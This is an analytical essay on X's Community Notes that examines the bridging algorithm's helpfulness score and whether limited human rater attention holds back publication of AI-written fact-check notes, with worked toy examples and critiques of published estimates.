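# Volunteer rater attention as the limit on AI-written fact-check notes

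## How volunteer ratings decide which notes are published

Community Notes is a programme on the social network X in which volunteers write short notes that add context to posts, mostly ones they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note, and the public sees it only if the ratings are good enough. Until then, only the programme's contributors can see it. The company, then called Twitter, started the programme in January 2021 as a small American pilot named Birdwatch. It renamed the programme Community Notes in November 2022 and opened it to other countries over the next two years. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since built or tested similar programmes.

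For most of that time, people both wrote and rated the notes. Since September 2025, X has also let automated accounts propose notes, while people still do all the rating. Software can now do the research and wording in bulk, but each rating still takes a person's time. Whether raters' attention now limits how many notes reach the public depends partly on what a rating does.

### From request to status

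A note often starts with a request. Any X user with a verified phone number can ask for a note on a post; Social Media Today reported an initial limit of five requests a day. According to *Request a Note* (2025), once enough people have asked, an alert appears under the post for "top writers", contributors whose earlier notes have done well, who can choose whether to write one. Human writers can also write a note on any post without waiting for a request.

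An AI note writer is an automated account that proposes notes through X's developer interface, working from feeds of posts that X assembles. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs Community Notes, describes the arrangement. X fills the feeds according to how much demand for a note each post has attracted, counting both formal requests and looser signals, such as a reply asking X's chatbot "@grok is this true?". In June 2026 the smallest feed held about 430 posts a day and the largest about 24,400. The AI writer picks a post, looks for sources, drafts a note and submits it, within a daily limit that X sets for each account.

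From there human and AI notes go into the same pool, although purple text on the rating form tells raters which notes a machine wrote. Raters come across most notes by chance. During the pilot, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, found that people gave a large majority of their ratings on posts they met while using Twitter in the ordinary way, even though the programme had a page listing notes in need of ratings. A rater marks the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can add tags that explain the mark, such as "Incorrect information". X's scoring software then gives the note one of three statuses:

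- **Currently Rated Helpful.** Everyone on X can see the note under the post. This is a published note.
- **Currently Rated Not Helpful.** Raters have judged the note and turned it down. This is a rejected note.
- **Needs More Ratings.** The software has reached no decision. This is an undecided note, and the official label is a little misleading, because a note can collect a great many ratings and stay here.

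Half of the notes that got a decision between September 2025 and March 2026 got it within about six hours, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis of X's public data by the R Street Institute, an American think tank.

According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026), contributors need at least six months on X, a verified phone number and a clean record to join. At first they can only rate notes. Each rating that matches a note's eventual status raises the contributor's "rating impact", and each mismatch lowers it. Contributors can start writing notes when their score reaches 5.

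### The helpfulness score

The obvious way to decide would be to count votes, and an early version of Birdwatch did: it recommended a note once 84% of its ratings were helpful. A group of like-minded raters can meet that standard by themselves. Wojcik and colleagues replaced it with a bridging algorithm, a scoring method that favours notes which people who usually disagree both find helpful. Its core is a formula that predicts the rating a given person u will give to a given note n:

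predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The software codes a helpful rating as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0, then searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings.

- μ is a constant for the whole system, the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater's leniency. Some people mark nearly everything helpful.
- f_u · f_n is the match of viewpoints. Each rater and each note gets a position on a line running through zero. If the two positions lie on the same side, their product is positive and the formula predicts a better rating; on opposite sides, a worse one.
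- i_n is what remains: how helpful people find the note beyond what leniency and viewpoint account for. This is the helpfulness score, and it decides the note's fate.

The software infers raters' positions from their ratings alone, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. It places people who rate the same notes similarly near one another. Community Notes estimates this viewpoint term in order to set it aside, whereas a shop or streaming service can use the term in the same kind of model to predict what each customer will like.

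The software also penalizes large values. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), which refitted the model on X's public data, gives the penalty weights as 0.15 on the square of each intercept (i_u and i_n) and 0.03 on the square of each position. An intercept is thus penalized five times as heavily as a position of the same size, so when either helpfulness or viewpoint could explain the ratings, the model attributes them mostly to viewpoint.

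To illustrate the effect, suppose two invented notes each receive ten ratings, all helpful. Suppose also that μ is 0.2, no rater is unusually lenient or strict, and each rater is placed at either −1 ("left") or +1 ("right").

| | Left raters | Right raters | Note's position (f_n) | Helpfulness score (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 5 helpful | 5 helpful | 0 | 0.79 |
| Note B | none | 10 helpful | 0.67 | 0.13 |

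In both cases, viewpoint and helpfulness together have to make up the gap of 0.8 between the baseline of 0.2 and the ratings of 1. Viewpoint can't help with note A, because moving the note to the right would improve the prediction for five raters and worsen it equally for the other five. The whole gap, except for a small amount lost to the penalty, therefore goes into the helpfulness score. For note B, viewpoint and helpfulness explain the ratings equally well, so the split depends on the penalty, which is smallest when viewpoint accounts for five parts of the gap and helpfulness for one. Note B's helpfulness score is therefore about 0.13, one sixth of 0.8.

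X publishes a note when its score reaches about 0.40, so note A appears and note B does not. More support of the same kind would not help note B: with a hundred helpful ratings from the right and none from the left, its score would still round to 0.13. Five helpful ratings from the left, added to its original ten, would lift it to 0.79. If those five left raters marked it not helpful instead, it would come out at 0.30, still short. What a rating is worth to a note therefore depends heavily on who gives it. (The real calculation estimates the raters' positions at the same time as the notes', and those positions do not fall neatly on two points.)

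Cases like note B are common enough that R Street treats them as a separate group. A note may collect dozens of ratings, most of them favourable, and remain undecided because the favourable ratings come from one side. X does not reject such a note, since raters from the other side could still rate it favourably.

According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), notes are rejected if they score below −0.05. Notes that score between −0.05 and 0.40 remain undecided. Rejection can count against the note's author and the raters who marked it helpful.

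Miller and colleagues report that, whatever its score, a note in practice needs at least 10 ratings to be published and at least 5 to be rejected. In the pilot, 5 were enough for either. The penalties also keep the score of a note with few ratings low, so the first few ratings affect it less than they seem to.

X applies several checks in addition to the formula. It requires the note's own position to be within 0.5 of zero, which note B would also fail. It requires a minimum surplus of helpful ratings, looks at the tags raters attach, and runs extra versions of the model for particular topics and groups of users. It also discards ratings from people who disagree too often with notes' final status, a filter that *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) describes as a defence against low-quality raters. Even so, the basic score largely determines which notes are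 published. When Andreou and Sirivianos estimated it independently, a published note outscored a rejected one in 99.3% of random pairs. The figure was 88% when they compared published notes with all others, including undecided ones.

Andreou and Sirivianos mainly criticize the model's use of a single line of viewpoints. When they fitted the model with two lines, one captured left–right politics and the other captured something they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also hardly divided raters on the second line, but 11.7% of those that divided them most on it. Some of the unpublished notes may simply have been worse, because their helpfulness scores were low in both versions of the model, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave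 open whether X should publish them. But a shortage of raters did not keep these notes from being published, since each had at least 100 ratings.

### Machines may write, only people may rate

A few months before X admitted AI writers, academics and members of the Community Notes team made the case for this division of labour in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025). They argued that people trust a note because of who approved it and care much less about who drafted it. Language models could therefore help write notes without harming the programme's legitimacy, as long as a varied group of people decided which ones to publish. The paper also listed "rater overload" among the risks of its proposal.

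X's interface for AI writers enforces the rule that only humans rate notes. An AI writer can use it to fetch posts, test a draft, submit or delete a note, and read the ratings and status of its earlier notes, but not to rate notes. The account behind an AI writer also must not already belong to a Community Notes contributor. Nathan Young, an independent developer, describes the same division of work in *World's First AI Community Note* (2025), an account of an early bot that writes notes while humans vote on whether anyone sees them. The rule still allows AI to help raters. Li and colleagues themselves suggest tools that would check a note's sources for a rater, who would still cast the rating.

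### The growth of AI notes, and who runs the writers

X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. R Street counted 93 AI notes that month and 8,109 in February 2026. In March, AI accounts wrote 12.7% of notes. People continued to write roughly 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month throughout, so the AI notes added to human output rather than replacing it.

According to Miller and colleagues, a single AI writer, the Community Writer, produced 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026. If that figure is comparable to R Street's, the AI share had more than tripled in three months.

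A small number of accounts wrote most of the AI notes. In November 2025, Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that a bot with the randomly assigned name Zesty Walnut Grackle had become the programme's top contributor, with 1,143 notes since the start of September. An early count by the Tow Center, published in the Columbia Journalism Review, found that eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10% of the notes published each day. Indicator, the publication Mantzarlis writes for, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of published notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Data from Indicator's tracker, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, show that the seven-day average AI share of published notes peaked at 58.8% on 5 May and was 53.6% in the latest available copy, also from May. The tracker's AI share includes notes that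 an AI started and people then revised.

According to Miller and colleagues' paper, the Community Notes team itself built the Community Writer and runs it through several accounts, which wrote 52% of all published notes in June 2026. Indicator's account therefore needs correcting. It called the bots anonymous and wrote that power over the programme was passing to a "tiny group of hobbyists and researchers", but the eight accounts it had counted the month before very probably included some of the Community Writer's, given their volume. The team states that the Community Writer uses only the public interface and obeys the same limits as any outsider's bot, and it has released the code. Outsiders also take part, including academic groups and independent developers, but there are few of them. Of 65 accounts that began the admission process, 32 went on to put a note before raters and 19 were still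 active, including X's own.

The number of raters is harder to determine. X's enrolment file held 1,407,713 records in March 2026, but a record shows only that someone joined at some point. In data from June 2026, Andreou and Sirivianos found 1,067,909 people who had each made at least ten ratings over the programme's whole life. Ratings were spread very unevenly across people, with a Gini index of 0.718. The index is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when one person does everything.

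The number of new ratings gives a better idea of current effort. X's public data held 133.0 million ratings in late June 2025, and Andreou and Sirivianos fitted their model to 212.9 million in mid-June 2026. The later count leaves out the notes with the fewest ratings and the least active raters, so the difference implies at least 80 million new ratings in just under a year, or more than 225,000 a day. No published figure shows how many people rate notes in a typical month.

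## In what sense rater attention is the bottleneck

The R Street Institute examined 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that 334,636 (79%) were undecided when it downloaded the data. It attributes this largely to a lack of raters, writing that the programme receives far more notes than its volunteers can evaluate and that their attention is the "binding" constraint. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (Xing, Nakov and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a dataset for studying what makes a fact-check helpful, also attributes the large number of unpublished notes to slow rating.

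One test is whether X would publish more notes if people gave more ratings and nothing else changed, including the notes, the algorithm, and people's opinions of the notes. If it would, rater attention is a bottleneck. If it would publish about as many as before, something else is limiting publication. Rater attention needn't be the only bottleneck. According to Miller and colleagues, X published 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before it admitted AI writers, so a shortage of drafts had probably limited output too.

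### Four reasons a note stays undecided

- **Few people see the post.** Since raters meet most notes by chance, a note under a post that hardly anyone reads gets hardly any ratings.
- **Raters see the note and skip it.** Nobody has to rate anything. A rater may be in a hurry, know nothing about the subject, or think the note isn't worth the trouble.
- **Ratings split by viewpoint.** People on one side find the note helpful and people on the other side don't.
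- **Approval is too weak.** Raters on both sides are lukewarm or disagree among themselves, and the helpfulness score ends up between the thresholds for rejection and publication.

Low visibility and skipping are shortages of attention, unlike split ratings and weak approval, which a note can have however many people rate it. Two more invented notes illustrate this under the same assumptions as notes A and B. Each has twenty ratings, ten of them helpful.

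| | Left raters | Right raters | Helpfulness score | Score with 200 ratings in the same proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note C (weak approval) | 5 helpful, 5 not helpful | 5 helpful, 5 not helpful | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Note D (split ratings) | 10 not helpful | 10 helpful | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Both notes fall short of the 0.40 that publication requires, and ten times as many ratings would leave them where they are.

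A note with plenty of favourable ratings can also face a higher threshold for publication. *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a revision of X's documentation, describes a rule that raises the required score when the "Incorrect" tag is surprisingly common among raters whom the software would not have expected to use it on that note. More ratings would not necessarily help such a note either.

Note B from the earlier example, which only raters on the right had rated, is a less clear case. It had enough ratings in total and needed only a few helpful ones from the left. That is also a shortage of attention, but more rating overall would not fix it if the new ratings also came from the right. Community Notes' *Needs Your Help ranking* describes X's attempt to address this problem, a tab of posts whose notes need ratings, designed to make it more likely that people with diverse perspectives rate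 each note.

Each of these problems calls for a different remedy. If few people see a post, X can show its note to raters who would not otherwise have seen it, or writers can leave such posts alone. Leaving them alone matters less than it would for popular posts, because few people would read the published note. If raters skip a note, showing it to more people helps less, because many of them will skip it too. X could make rating quicker or more rewarding, or treat skips as mild disapproval. A note with weak approval needs better writing or better sources, unless raters think the post never needed a note, which is their most common complaint about AI notes. If ratings are split, the note may need more neutral wording, or X may need a different algorithm. It may also be right to change nothing, because the algorithm exists partly to keep one-sided notes from the public.

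### How many undecided notes lack ratings

Miller and colleagues report that 54% of undecided notes from 2 to 29 June 2026, excluding those their writers had deleted, had fewer than 10 ratings. That is below the practical minimum for publication, so none of these notes could have appeared, however good they were. The other 46% had enough ratings to qualify but were still undecided.

Miller and colleagues attribute the low counts to the programme being voluntary. Contributors can write notes on posts that few people see, and can choose not to rate notes that they "don't find helpful". If raters mostly skip notes they think are poor, some of the missing ratings would have been unfavourable, and collecting them would lead to fewer published notes than the 54% figure might suggest.

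Outsiders can't tell how much of the 54% comes from each cause. X's public data include the ratings a note received but, as R Street points out, no engagement figures for the post it is attached to. A note that nobody came across therefore looks the same as one that a thousand raters saw but didn't rate. X presumably has the viewing figures needed to separate the two causes, but Miller and colleagues do not break down the 54% by cause.

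The total number of ratings does not look small, but rater attention is scarce on particular notes. R Street's data contain about 33.6 million ratings on the notes it studied, an average of 79 per note, or roughly eight times the minimum for publication. The data come from earlier months than the 54% figure, but the two together suggest that ratings are concentrated on some notes while many others get almost none. An even spread would give every note enough ratings to be eligible for publication, but it would waste ratings on plainly bad notes.

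Among the notes in R Street's data that got a decision, about three quarters got it within 15 hours and 90% within about 45 hours. If raters were working steadily through a backlog, many decisions would come days or weeks later, so most undecided notes are not simply waiting in a queue. More likely, ratings arrive while a post is circulating and then largely stop, so a note that misses that period may never get enough ratings for a decision.

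X deliberately delays the publication of notes, but only by a few hours at most. According to X's documentation from March 2025, a note that meets the standard for publication stays undecided for at least another 30 minutes to gather more ratings. The wait can last up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicts that the note would soon lose its published status.

Some notes are undecided because more ratings arrived. In Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes*, the Tow Center describes a note that refuted a claim the account Shadow of Ezra had posted about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. X published the note about three hours after the post. Shadow of Ezra then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to rate the note not helpful, and after about a day the note was undecided again. This doesn't prove that the appeal caused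 the change, but the Tow Center found at least twenty other cases in which this channel or a second one urged subscribers to rate notes a certain way.

Reversals of this kind are not rare. R Street recorded the time of a first decision for 72,394 notes, but only 57,639 had a decision when it downloaded the data. Most of the other 14,755 had probably been published or rejected and then returned to undecided. They would make up about 4% of all undecided notes, and a lack of ratings is a poor explanation for their undecided status.

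### What R Street counted as under-reviewed

R Street tried to separate the quality of notes from the shortage of ratings by introducing the verdict success rate, which leaves out undecided notes and divides published notes by the total published or rejected. X had published 5,673 of the 6,391 AI notes with a decision (88.8%) and 35,118 of the 51,248 human notes with one (68.5%). When undecided notes are included, the shares fall to 18.0% for AI notes and 8.9% for human notes. R Street attributes much of this drop to good notes that go unpublished because there are too few raters.

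To estimate the waste, it sorted the 22,499 undecided AI notes by whether they had the label "FIRM_REJECT" in X's scoring system, and called the 7,040 without the label genuinely under-reviewed. R Street describes the label as a filter for notes whose early ratings are politically polarized.

Those 7,040 notes are 31% of the undecided AI notes. By R Street's sorting, divided ratings had held back the other 69%, about 15,500 notes. This is in tension with R Street's statement that rater attention is the binding constraint. It doesn't necessarily conflict with Miller and colleagues' 54%, which covers human as well as AI notes and comes from later months. That figure also depends on how many ratings a note has, whereas R Street sorted notes by label, so a note with six ratings could count as under-reviewed in one analysis and as polarized in the other.

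The 69% is only as reliable as R Street's reading of the label, and R Street gives conflicting accounts of what the label means. In its introduction, it writes that raters with other perspectives could still supply the support a labelled note lacks. In explaining the verdict success rate, it adds that the other side hasn't rated the note, rather than having rated it unfavourably. But when it counts the under-reviewed notes, it excludes the labelled ones, saying additional ratings "could not rescue" them. Later, it describes them as notes that a majority endorsed and a sizeable minority opposed.

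If one side has not rated a note, it resembles note B, and ratings from that side might get it published. If one side has rated the note and disapproved, it resembles note D, and more of the same ratings would not get it published. Notes of the first kind should be counted as short of rater attention, but R Street's count of 7,040 leaves them out.

X's documentation better supports the view that further ratings could rescue a labelled note, at least in principle. X keeps recalculating a note's status as ratings come in, and the delay it describes is meant to let more ratings settle doubtful cases. *Update ranking-notes.md* also describes how several scoring models assess notes before X settles on a single final status. FIRM_REJECT is therefore probably a provisional result from one part of the process, based on the ratings available at the time. R Street itself counts these notes as undecided,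 not rejected.

The documentation also suggests that the label may not always mean polarization. X can withhold publication on other grounds, such as the unexpected "Incorrect" tags described above, and some labelled notes may have had weak approval. So the 15,500 notes could include some rated mainly by one side, some that divided raters and some that were mediocre. A researcher could learn much more about the bottleneck by counting how many of these notes had a substantial number of ratings from both sides than by relying on the label. This is possible because X publishes the individual ratings and its scoring code can estimate each rater's viewpoint.

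### How many more notes X would publish

R Street multiplied each AI writer's under-reviewed notes by that writer's verdict success rate. For example, the most prolific writer had 1,271 under-reviewed notes and a success rate of 93.5%, or 1,188 more published notes. The total across all AI writers was 6,193 more notes. X would have published 11,866 AI notes instead of 5,673, slightly more than double. R Street calls the projection conservative and uses it to argue for giving proven writers priority with raters.

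The calculation assumes that notes with few ratings, once properly rated, would succeed as often as notes that already have a decision. This creates a selection problem. A note can get enough ratings and still be undecided, like notes C and D, and the verdict success rate leaves out all such notes.

Miller and colleagues report that, among human notes with at least 10 ratings or a decision, X published 10.4% and rejected 9.0%, leaving about 81% undecided despite having enough ratings. The verdict success rate for this group would be 54%, even though only about one in ten of the notes was published.

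R Street's data allow a similar correction for AI notes. Excluding the 7,040 under-reviewed notes and 2,574 that had no status yet leaves 21,850 AI notes, of which X had published 26%. If the under-reviewed notes were published at the same rate, X would publish about 1,830 more, less than a third of R Street's projection.

| Assumed share of the 7,040 notes that X would publish | Where the share comes from | Additional published notes |
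|---|---|---|
| 88% | R Street: each AI writer's verdict success rate | 6,193 |
| 26% | R Street's data: all AI notes with a status, except under-reviewed ones | about 1,830 |
| 10.4% | Miller and colleagues: human notes with at least 10 ratings or a decision | about 730 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic for AI notes, which did better than human ones throughout R Street's study. The middle row seems the most reasonable starting point. It may be too high because the under-reviewed notes probably include many that raters saw but didn't rate, and those are likely to be worse than average. But it may also be too low, because the 21,850 notes include one-sided ones like note B, some of which would succeed if the additional ratings came from both sides.

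AI writers can also raise their verdict success rate without producing more good notes, by withdrawing weak ones before raters reject them. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 the Community Writer was deleting notes that early ratings suggested would fail, which lowered its number of rejections. If AI writers were already doing this during the months R Street studied, part of their 88.8% comes from deleting weak notes early.

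Some of the under-reviewed notes may also have been new. R Street downloaded its data on 23 March 2026 and suggests that the publication rate for March was lower because some notes had not yet had time to collect ratings. X would have published some of those notes without any increase in rating, so they shouldn't count as a gain from more rater attention.

On the middle assumption, about 32% more AI notes would have been published if every under-reviewed note had received enough ratings. Rater attention therefore passes the test for a bottleneck, but it limits publication much less than R Street's doubling implies. Readership would probably grow less than the number of published notes, since many of the under-reviewed notes are presumably on posts that few people see.

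X could replace these assumptions with a measurement by running an experiment. It could randomly choose notes with too few ratings, show them to a politically mixed group of raters while the posts were still circulating, and compare how many it then published with how many it published from a similar group of notes left alone. Choosing at random would remove the selection problem. X would also learn how many raters saw a note but chose not to rate it.

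## Whether more notes dilute the ratings each one gets

Li and colleagues warned in June 2025 that language models could write so many notes that raters would be unable to keep up, or would spread themselves so thinly that the most important notes got too little attention. AI accounts can't rate notes, so each note they add means more work for human raters. Mantzarlis wrote in Indicator in October 2025 that the backlog of undecided notes could grow, and that X could publish a smaller share of the notes people write.

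The share of notes that X publishes had fallen before AI writers arrived. Mantzarlis reported that it fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, when people still wrote all the notes. A low share in later months therefore does not by itself show that AI notes are crowding out human ones.

The dilution argument rests on three assumptions:

- People give about the same total number of ratings however many notes there are.
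- New notes take ratings that other notes would otherwise have received.
- A note with too few ratings can't get a decision.

In practice, a note needs at least 10 ratings to be published and at least 5 to be rejected. It is much less clear that the total number of ratings is fixed, or that new notes take ratings from other notes.

### Why few ratings lower a note's score

Losing ratings can hurt even a note that stays above the minimum. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the penalty pulling a note's helpfulness score towards zero doesn't change with the number of ratings, while each additional rating pulls the score towards the value that best fits the ratings. The penalty therefore has more influence when a note has fewer ratings.

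In the simplified setting of notes A to D, a note that both sides like equally gets this score:

score = full value × n / (n + 0.15)

Here n is the number of ratings, and the full value is the score the note would approach with unlimited ratings. With ten ratings, a note's score is 98.5% of its full value, which is why note A scored 0.79 instead of 0.80. So the penalty alone lowers a note's score very little once it has enough ratings to qualify for publication.

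Chance probably does more damage, because a small group of raters is more likely to be politically lopsided. The algorithm then attributes much of their approval to viewpoint, as it did with note B. If left and right raters are equally common and turn up at random, four raters will all come from the same side one time in eight, and ten raters will do so one time in 512.

Li and Bakker unintentionally showed what happens when ratings are scarce. To compare AI and human notes fairly, they rescored 1,674 notes using only ratings from people who had rated every note on the post. That left 13,721 ratings, or about 8 per note. In their full sample, X had published 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. In the rescored set, 2.4% of AI notes and 1.9% of human notes qualified. Average scores fell only from about 0.25 to about 0.20, but that put most of the successful notes below the threshold.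 The comparison is rough because the two sets don't cover exactly the same posts, but Li and Bakker also attribute the drop to the smaller number of ratings.

### How the loss depends on where ratings go

A toy formula makes the effect easier to see. It replaces 0.15 with 5, so that one number stands for both the penalty and the bad luck of a lopsided group. (The 5 is purely for illustration, and X doesn't use it.)

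score = full value × n / (n + 5)

A note with a full value of 0.50 needs 20 ratings to reach the publication threshold of 0.40. Suppose raters divide 20,000 ratings equally among notes of this kind. If there are 1,000 notes, each gets 20 ratings and X publishes all of them. If there are 1,250 equally good notes, each gets 16 ratings and scores 0.38, so X publishes none.

Better notes can withstand more dilution. A total of 20,000 ratings would be enough for 2,000 notes with a full value of 0.60, which need 10 ratings each, but for only 500 notes with a full value of 0.45, which need 40 each. As the number of notes grows, borderline notes are therefore the first to fall short of the ratings they need. This somewhat eases Li and colleagues' worry about the most important notes, though important notes aren't necessarily ones that both sides like.

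In practice, raters don't divide their attention equally, and the result depends heavily on how they divide it. Every note below has a full value of 0.50, and the total is always 20,000 ratings.

| Notes | How raters divide their ratings | Scores | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 each | 0.40 | 1,000 |
| 1,250 | 16 each | 0.38 | 0 |
| 1,250 | 20 each for 1,000 notes, none for 250 | 0.40 for the rated notes | 1,000 |
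| 1,000 | 100 each for 100 popular notes, about 11 each for the rest | 0.48 and 0.34 | 100 |
| 1,250 | 100 each for 100 popular notes, about 9 each for the rest | 0.48 and 0.32 | 100 |

The 250 extra notes do no harm if raters ignore them. They also do no harm if raters concentrate on popular posts, because the popular notes have more ratings than they need and the rest would have failed anyway. Even if a rival note took half the ratings from one of the popular notes, the popular note would still score 0.45 with its remaining 50. Dilution does the most damage when many notes have only slightly more ratings than they need.

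Many AI notes have only slightly more raters than they need for publication. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, counted the raters of notes from February to early May 2026. The median AI note had 12, two more than the practical minimum, while the median human note had 23. The averages were much higher, at 33.1 and 75.6, because some notes attract very many raters. If every note lost the same proportion of its ratings, AI notes would therefore tend to drop below the minimum sooner than human ones.

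### Competition under the same post

Notes can compete for raters in two ways. When a post has several notes, a person may rate only one of them. Notes on different posts can also compete, if rating one leaves a person less time to rate the others.

Li and Bakker's field study gives the best evidence on competition between notes on the same post. They built an AI writer that submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts between November 2025 and January 2026, and compared these with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. The data contained 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. The median AI note got 22 ratings and the median human note got 51.

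Timing seems to explain most of the gap. Unlike people, AI writers have to wait until enough users have flagged a post. On the 814 posts that had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. An earlier note has longer to collect ratings, and X displays it more prominently. When Li and Bakker compared only notes that appeared at about the same time, they found no shortfall for AI notes.

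| Largest time between the notes | AI notes | Human notes | Median ratings, AI | Median ratings, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 102 | 116 | 64 | 55 |
| 60 minutes | 190 | 215 | 54 | 57 |
| 90 minutes | 257 | 313 | 57 | 59 |

None of these differences in ratings is statistically significant, and the publication rates were also nearly equal (21.6% for AI notes and 22.8% for human notes in the 60-minute comparison). But the comparisons include only 6% to 16% of the AI notes, and the notes in them had unusually many ratings, probably because they were on posts that attracted attention quickly. The finding may not hold for posts that get less attention.

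Raters therefore don't seem to pass over a note just because an AI wrote it. But the human notes might still have received more ratings without the AI note beside them, since both notes could have lost ratings to each other and ended up with similar totals. Li and Bakker couldn't test this because every post in their sample had one of their AI notes, so they had no comparable posts without one.

When one note gains a rating, another note under the same post does not always lose one. Of the 42,521 raters, 10,345 (about a quarter) rated both an AI note and a human note under the same post at least once, so for them a second note sometimes led to a second rating.

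X has the data for a better test. According to Miller and colleagues, the Community Writer drafts notes with two different models, and in June 2026 it could submit both notes on a random 10% of posts if both passed its checks. X could take all the posts where both drafts passed and compare the first note's ratings on posts with a second note to its ratings on posts without one. Because chance decided which posts could get a second note, the difference would show how many ratings the second note takes from the first. Miller and colleagues don't report this comparison.

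### Revisions that start again without ratings

Revising a note can also divide its ratings between versions. Since February 2026, top writers on X have been able to flag a post and have X's chatbot, Grok, draft a "collaborative note". Contributors rate the draft and suggest changes, and Grok may then produce a new version. X treats each version as a separate note, so ratings of the old version don't count towards the new one.

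Most people who rate the first version of a collaborative note don't return to rate later versions. De and colleagues found that 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, and only 21.7% of them rated the fifth. The median collaborative note had only 5 raters across all its versions. X published 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes in the same period.

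De and colleagues suggest carrying some information from earlier ratings over to later versions. That would reduce the waste of ratings, but collaborative notes might still be published less often than other notes. They had the lowest average helpfulness scores, and about three quarters of the posts they covered had no other note. Those posts may have been harder to correct, or fewer people may have seen them.

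### Competition across the platform

AI and human notes are often under different posts. Among posts with a published note in June 2026, Miller and colleagues found that 42% had no human note, published or not, and 30% had no AI note, so at most 28% had both. If AI notes greatly reduce the number of ratings human notes get, much of that loss must come from competition between notes on different posts.

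The possible size of that loss depends on whether the total number of ratings is fixed, and no published monthly series shows whether it is. R Street's totals work out at about 165,000 ratings a day for notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. The two larger counts of X's data, from June 2025 and June 2026, imply more than 225,000 a day over that year. People may have rated more in the months R Street didn't cover, or R Street's files may have been missing some ratings. The figures are too inconsistent to show a trend.

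The total number of ratings may also not be fixed. Raters come across most notes by chance, so a note under a post that previously had none can prompt a rating the person would not otherwise have given. In the toy example, the 250 extra notes would not dilute the ratings if they brought in 5,000 new ones.

In the R Street Institute's data, 31,464 AI notes received 1,724,015 ratings, about 55 each, and 392,451 human notes received 31,895,441, about 81 each. In the worst case, every rating of an AI note would otherwise have gone to a human one, and human notes would have averaged about 86 ratings without AI notes. Human notes would then have lost only about 5% of their ratings, which would matter mainly to notes close to the minimum or the threshold.

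By June 2026, the possible loss was larger. According to Miller and colleagues' figures, the Community Writer submitted notes on about 40,000 posts in four weeks. Since it wrote 41% of all proposed notes, the total must have been about 98,000, compared with about 58,000 in an average four weeks of R Street's study. The Community Writer's notes received 22% of all ratings, so in the worst case, other notes lost 22% of the ratings they would otherwise have had. The actual loss was probably smaller, because some of those ratings would not have existed without the Community Writer's notes.

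De and colleagues' averages fall between these two periods. Human notes had about 76 raters each, 7% fewer than in R Street's data. AI notes had about 33, a drop of 40%. If the growing number of notes had reduced ratings evenly, human notes should have lost about the same proportion as AI notes. The much larger drop for AI notes probably has other causes as well. X gives successful AI writers larger feeds, which include posts that fewer people have flagged, and those posts may attract fewer raters. AI output was also growing, so a larger proportion of AI notes were recent and may still have been collecting ratings.

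### What faster decisions can show

R Street found that the median time from a note's submission to its first decision fell from about 7.5 hours at the start of its study to about 5 hours in early 2026. One might expect that time to rise if new notes were overwhelming raters. R Street concluded that more AI notes would not necessarily slow the process, but left open whether this would hold if AI wrote 20% or more of all notes. By June, the Community Writer alone was writing twice that share.

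The median time to a decision leaves out notes that never get one, which are the notes dilution would affect most. Suppose five notes get decisions after 2, 4, 6, 10 and 20 hours, so the median is 6 hours. If a shortage of ratings then keeps the two slowest notes from ever getting a decision, the median falls to 4 hours, and decisions look faster even though raters are deciding fewer notes.

The date of R Street's download may add to this effect. A note written the day before the download counted only if it was decided within that day. Slower notes from the final days were still undecided and so were left out, which makes the last month look faster than it was. The falling median is therefore consistent with raters either keeping up or leaving more notes undecided.

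### Published notes before and after AI writers

The number of notes X publishes is a more direct test. Miller and colleagues calculated their figure of an 86% rise by comparing the daily average for the 28 days to 1 September 2025, just before AI writers arrived, with the daily average for the 28 days to 20 September 2026. Both averages include notes by all writers.

The collapse in the toy example, where adding notes leaves fewer of them published, has not happened. But the figure has no control group. The news, the number of raters and the scoring rules could all have changed over the year, and the 2025 average came after a long decline in the share of notes that X published. Human notes could also have done worse even as the overall figure rose.

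Fewer human notes seem to be getting published. If the Community Writer still accounted for 52% of published notes in September, as it did in June, everyone else had at most 89 notes published for every 100 published before AI writers arrived.

The June figures point to a larger fall. The Community Writer had notes published on about 3,600 posts in those four weeks, which implies about 3,400 published notes from all other writers, including outside AI ones. In R Street's data, people alone averaged about 4,800 published notes every four weeks. People don't seem to have proposed correspondingly fewer notes in June. Writers other than the Community Writer proposed about 58,000, compared with an average of about 54,000 from people in R Street's data. This suggests that X published a smaller proportion of human notes in June than in the winter.

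| Period | Share of human notes published | Share of AI notes published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 8.2% | no AI writers yet | Mantzarlis |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 8.9% | 18.0% | R Street Institute |
| February to early May 2026 | 9.0% | 14.1% | De and colleagues |
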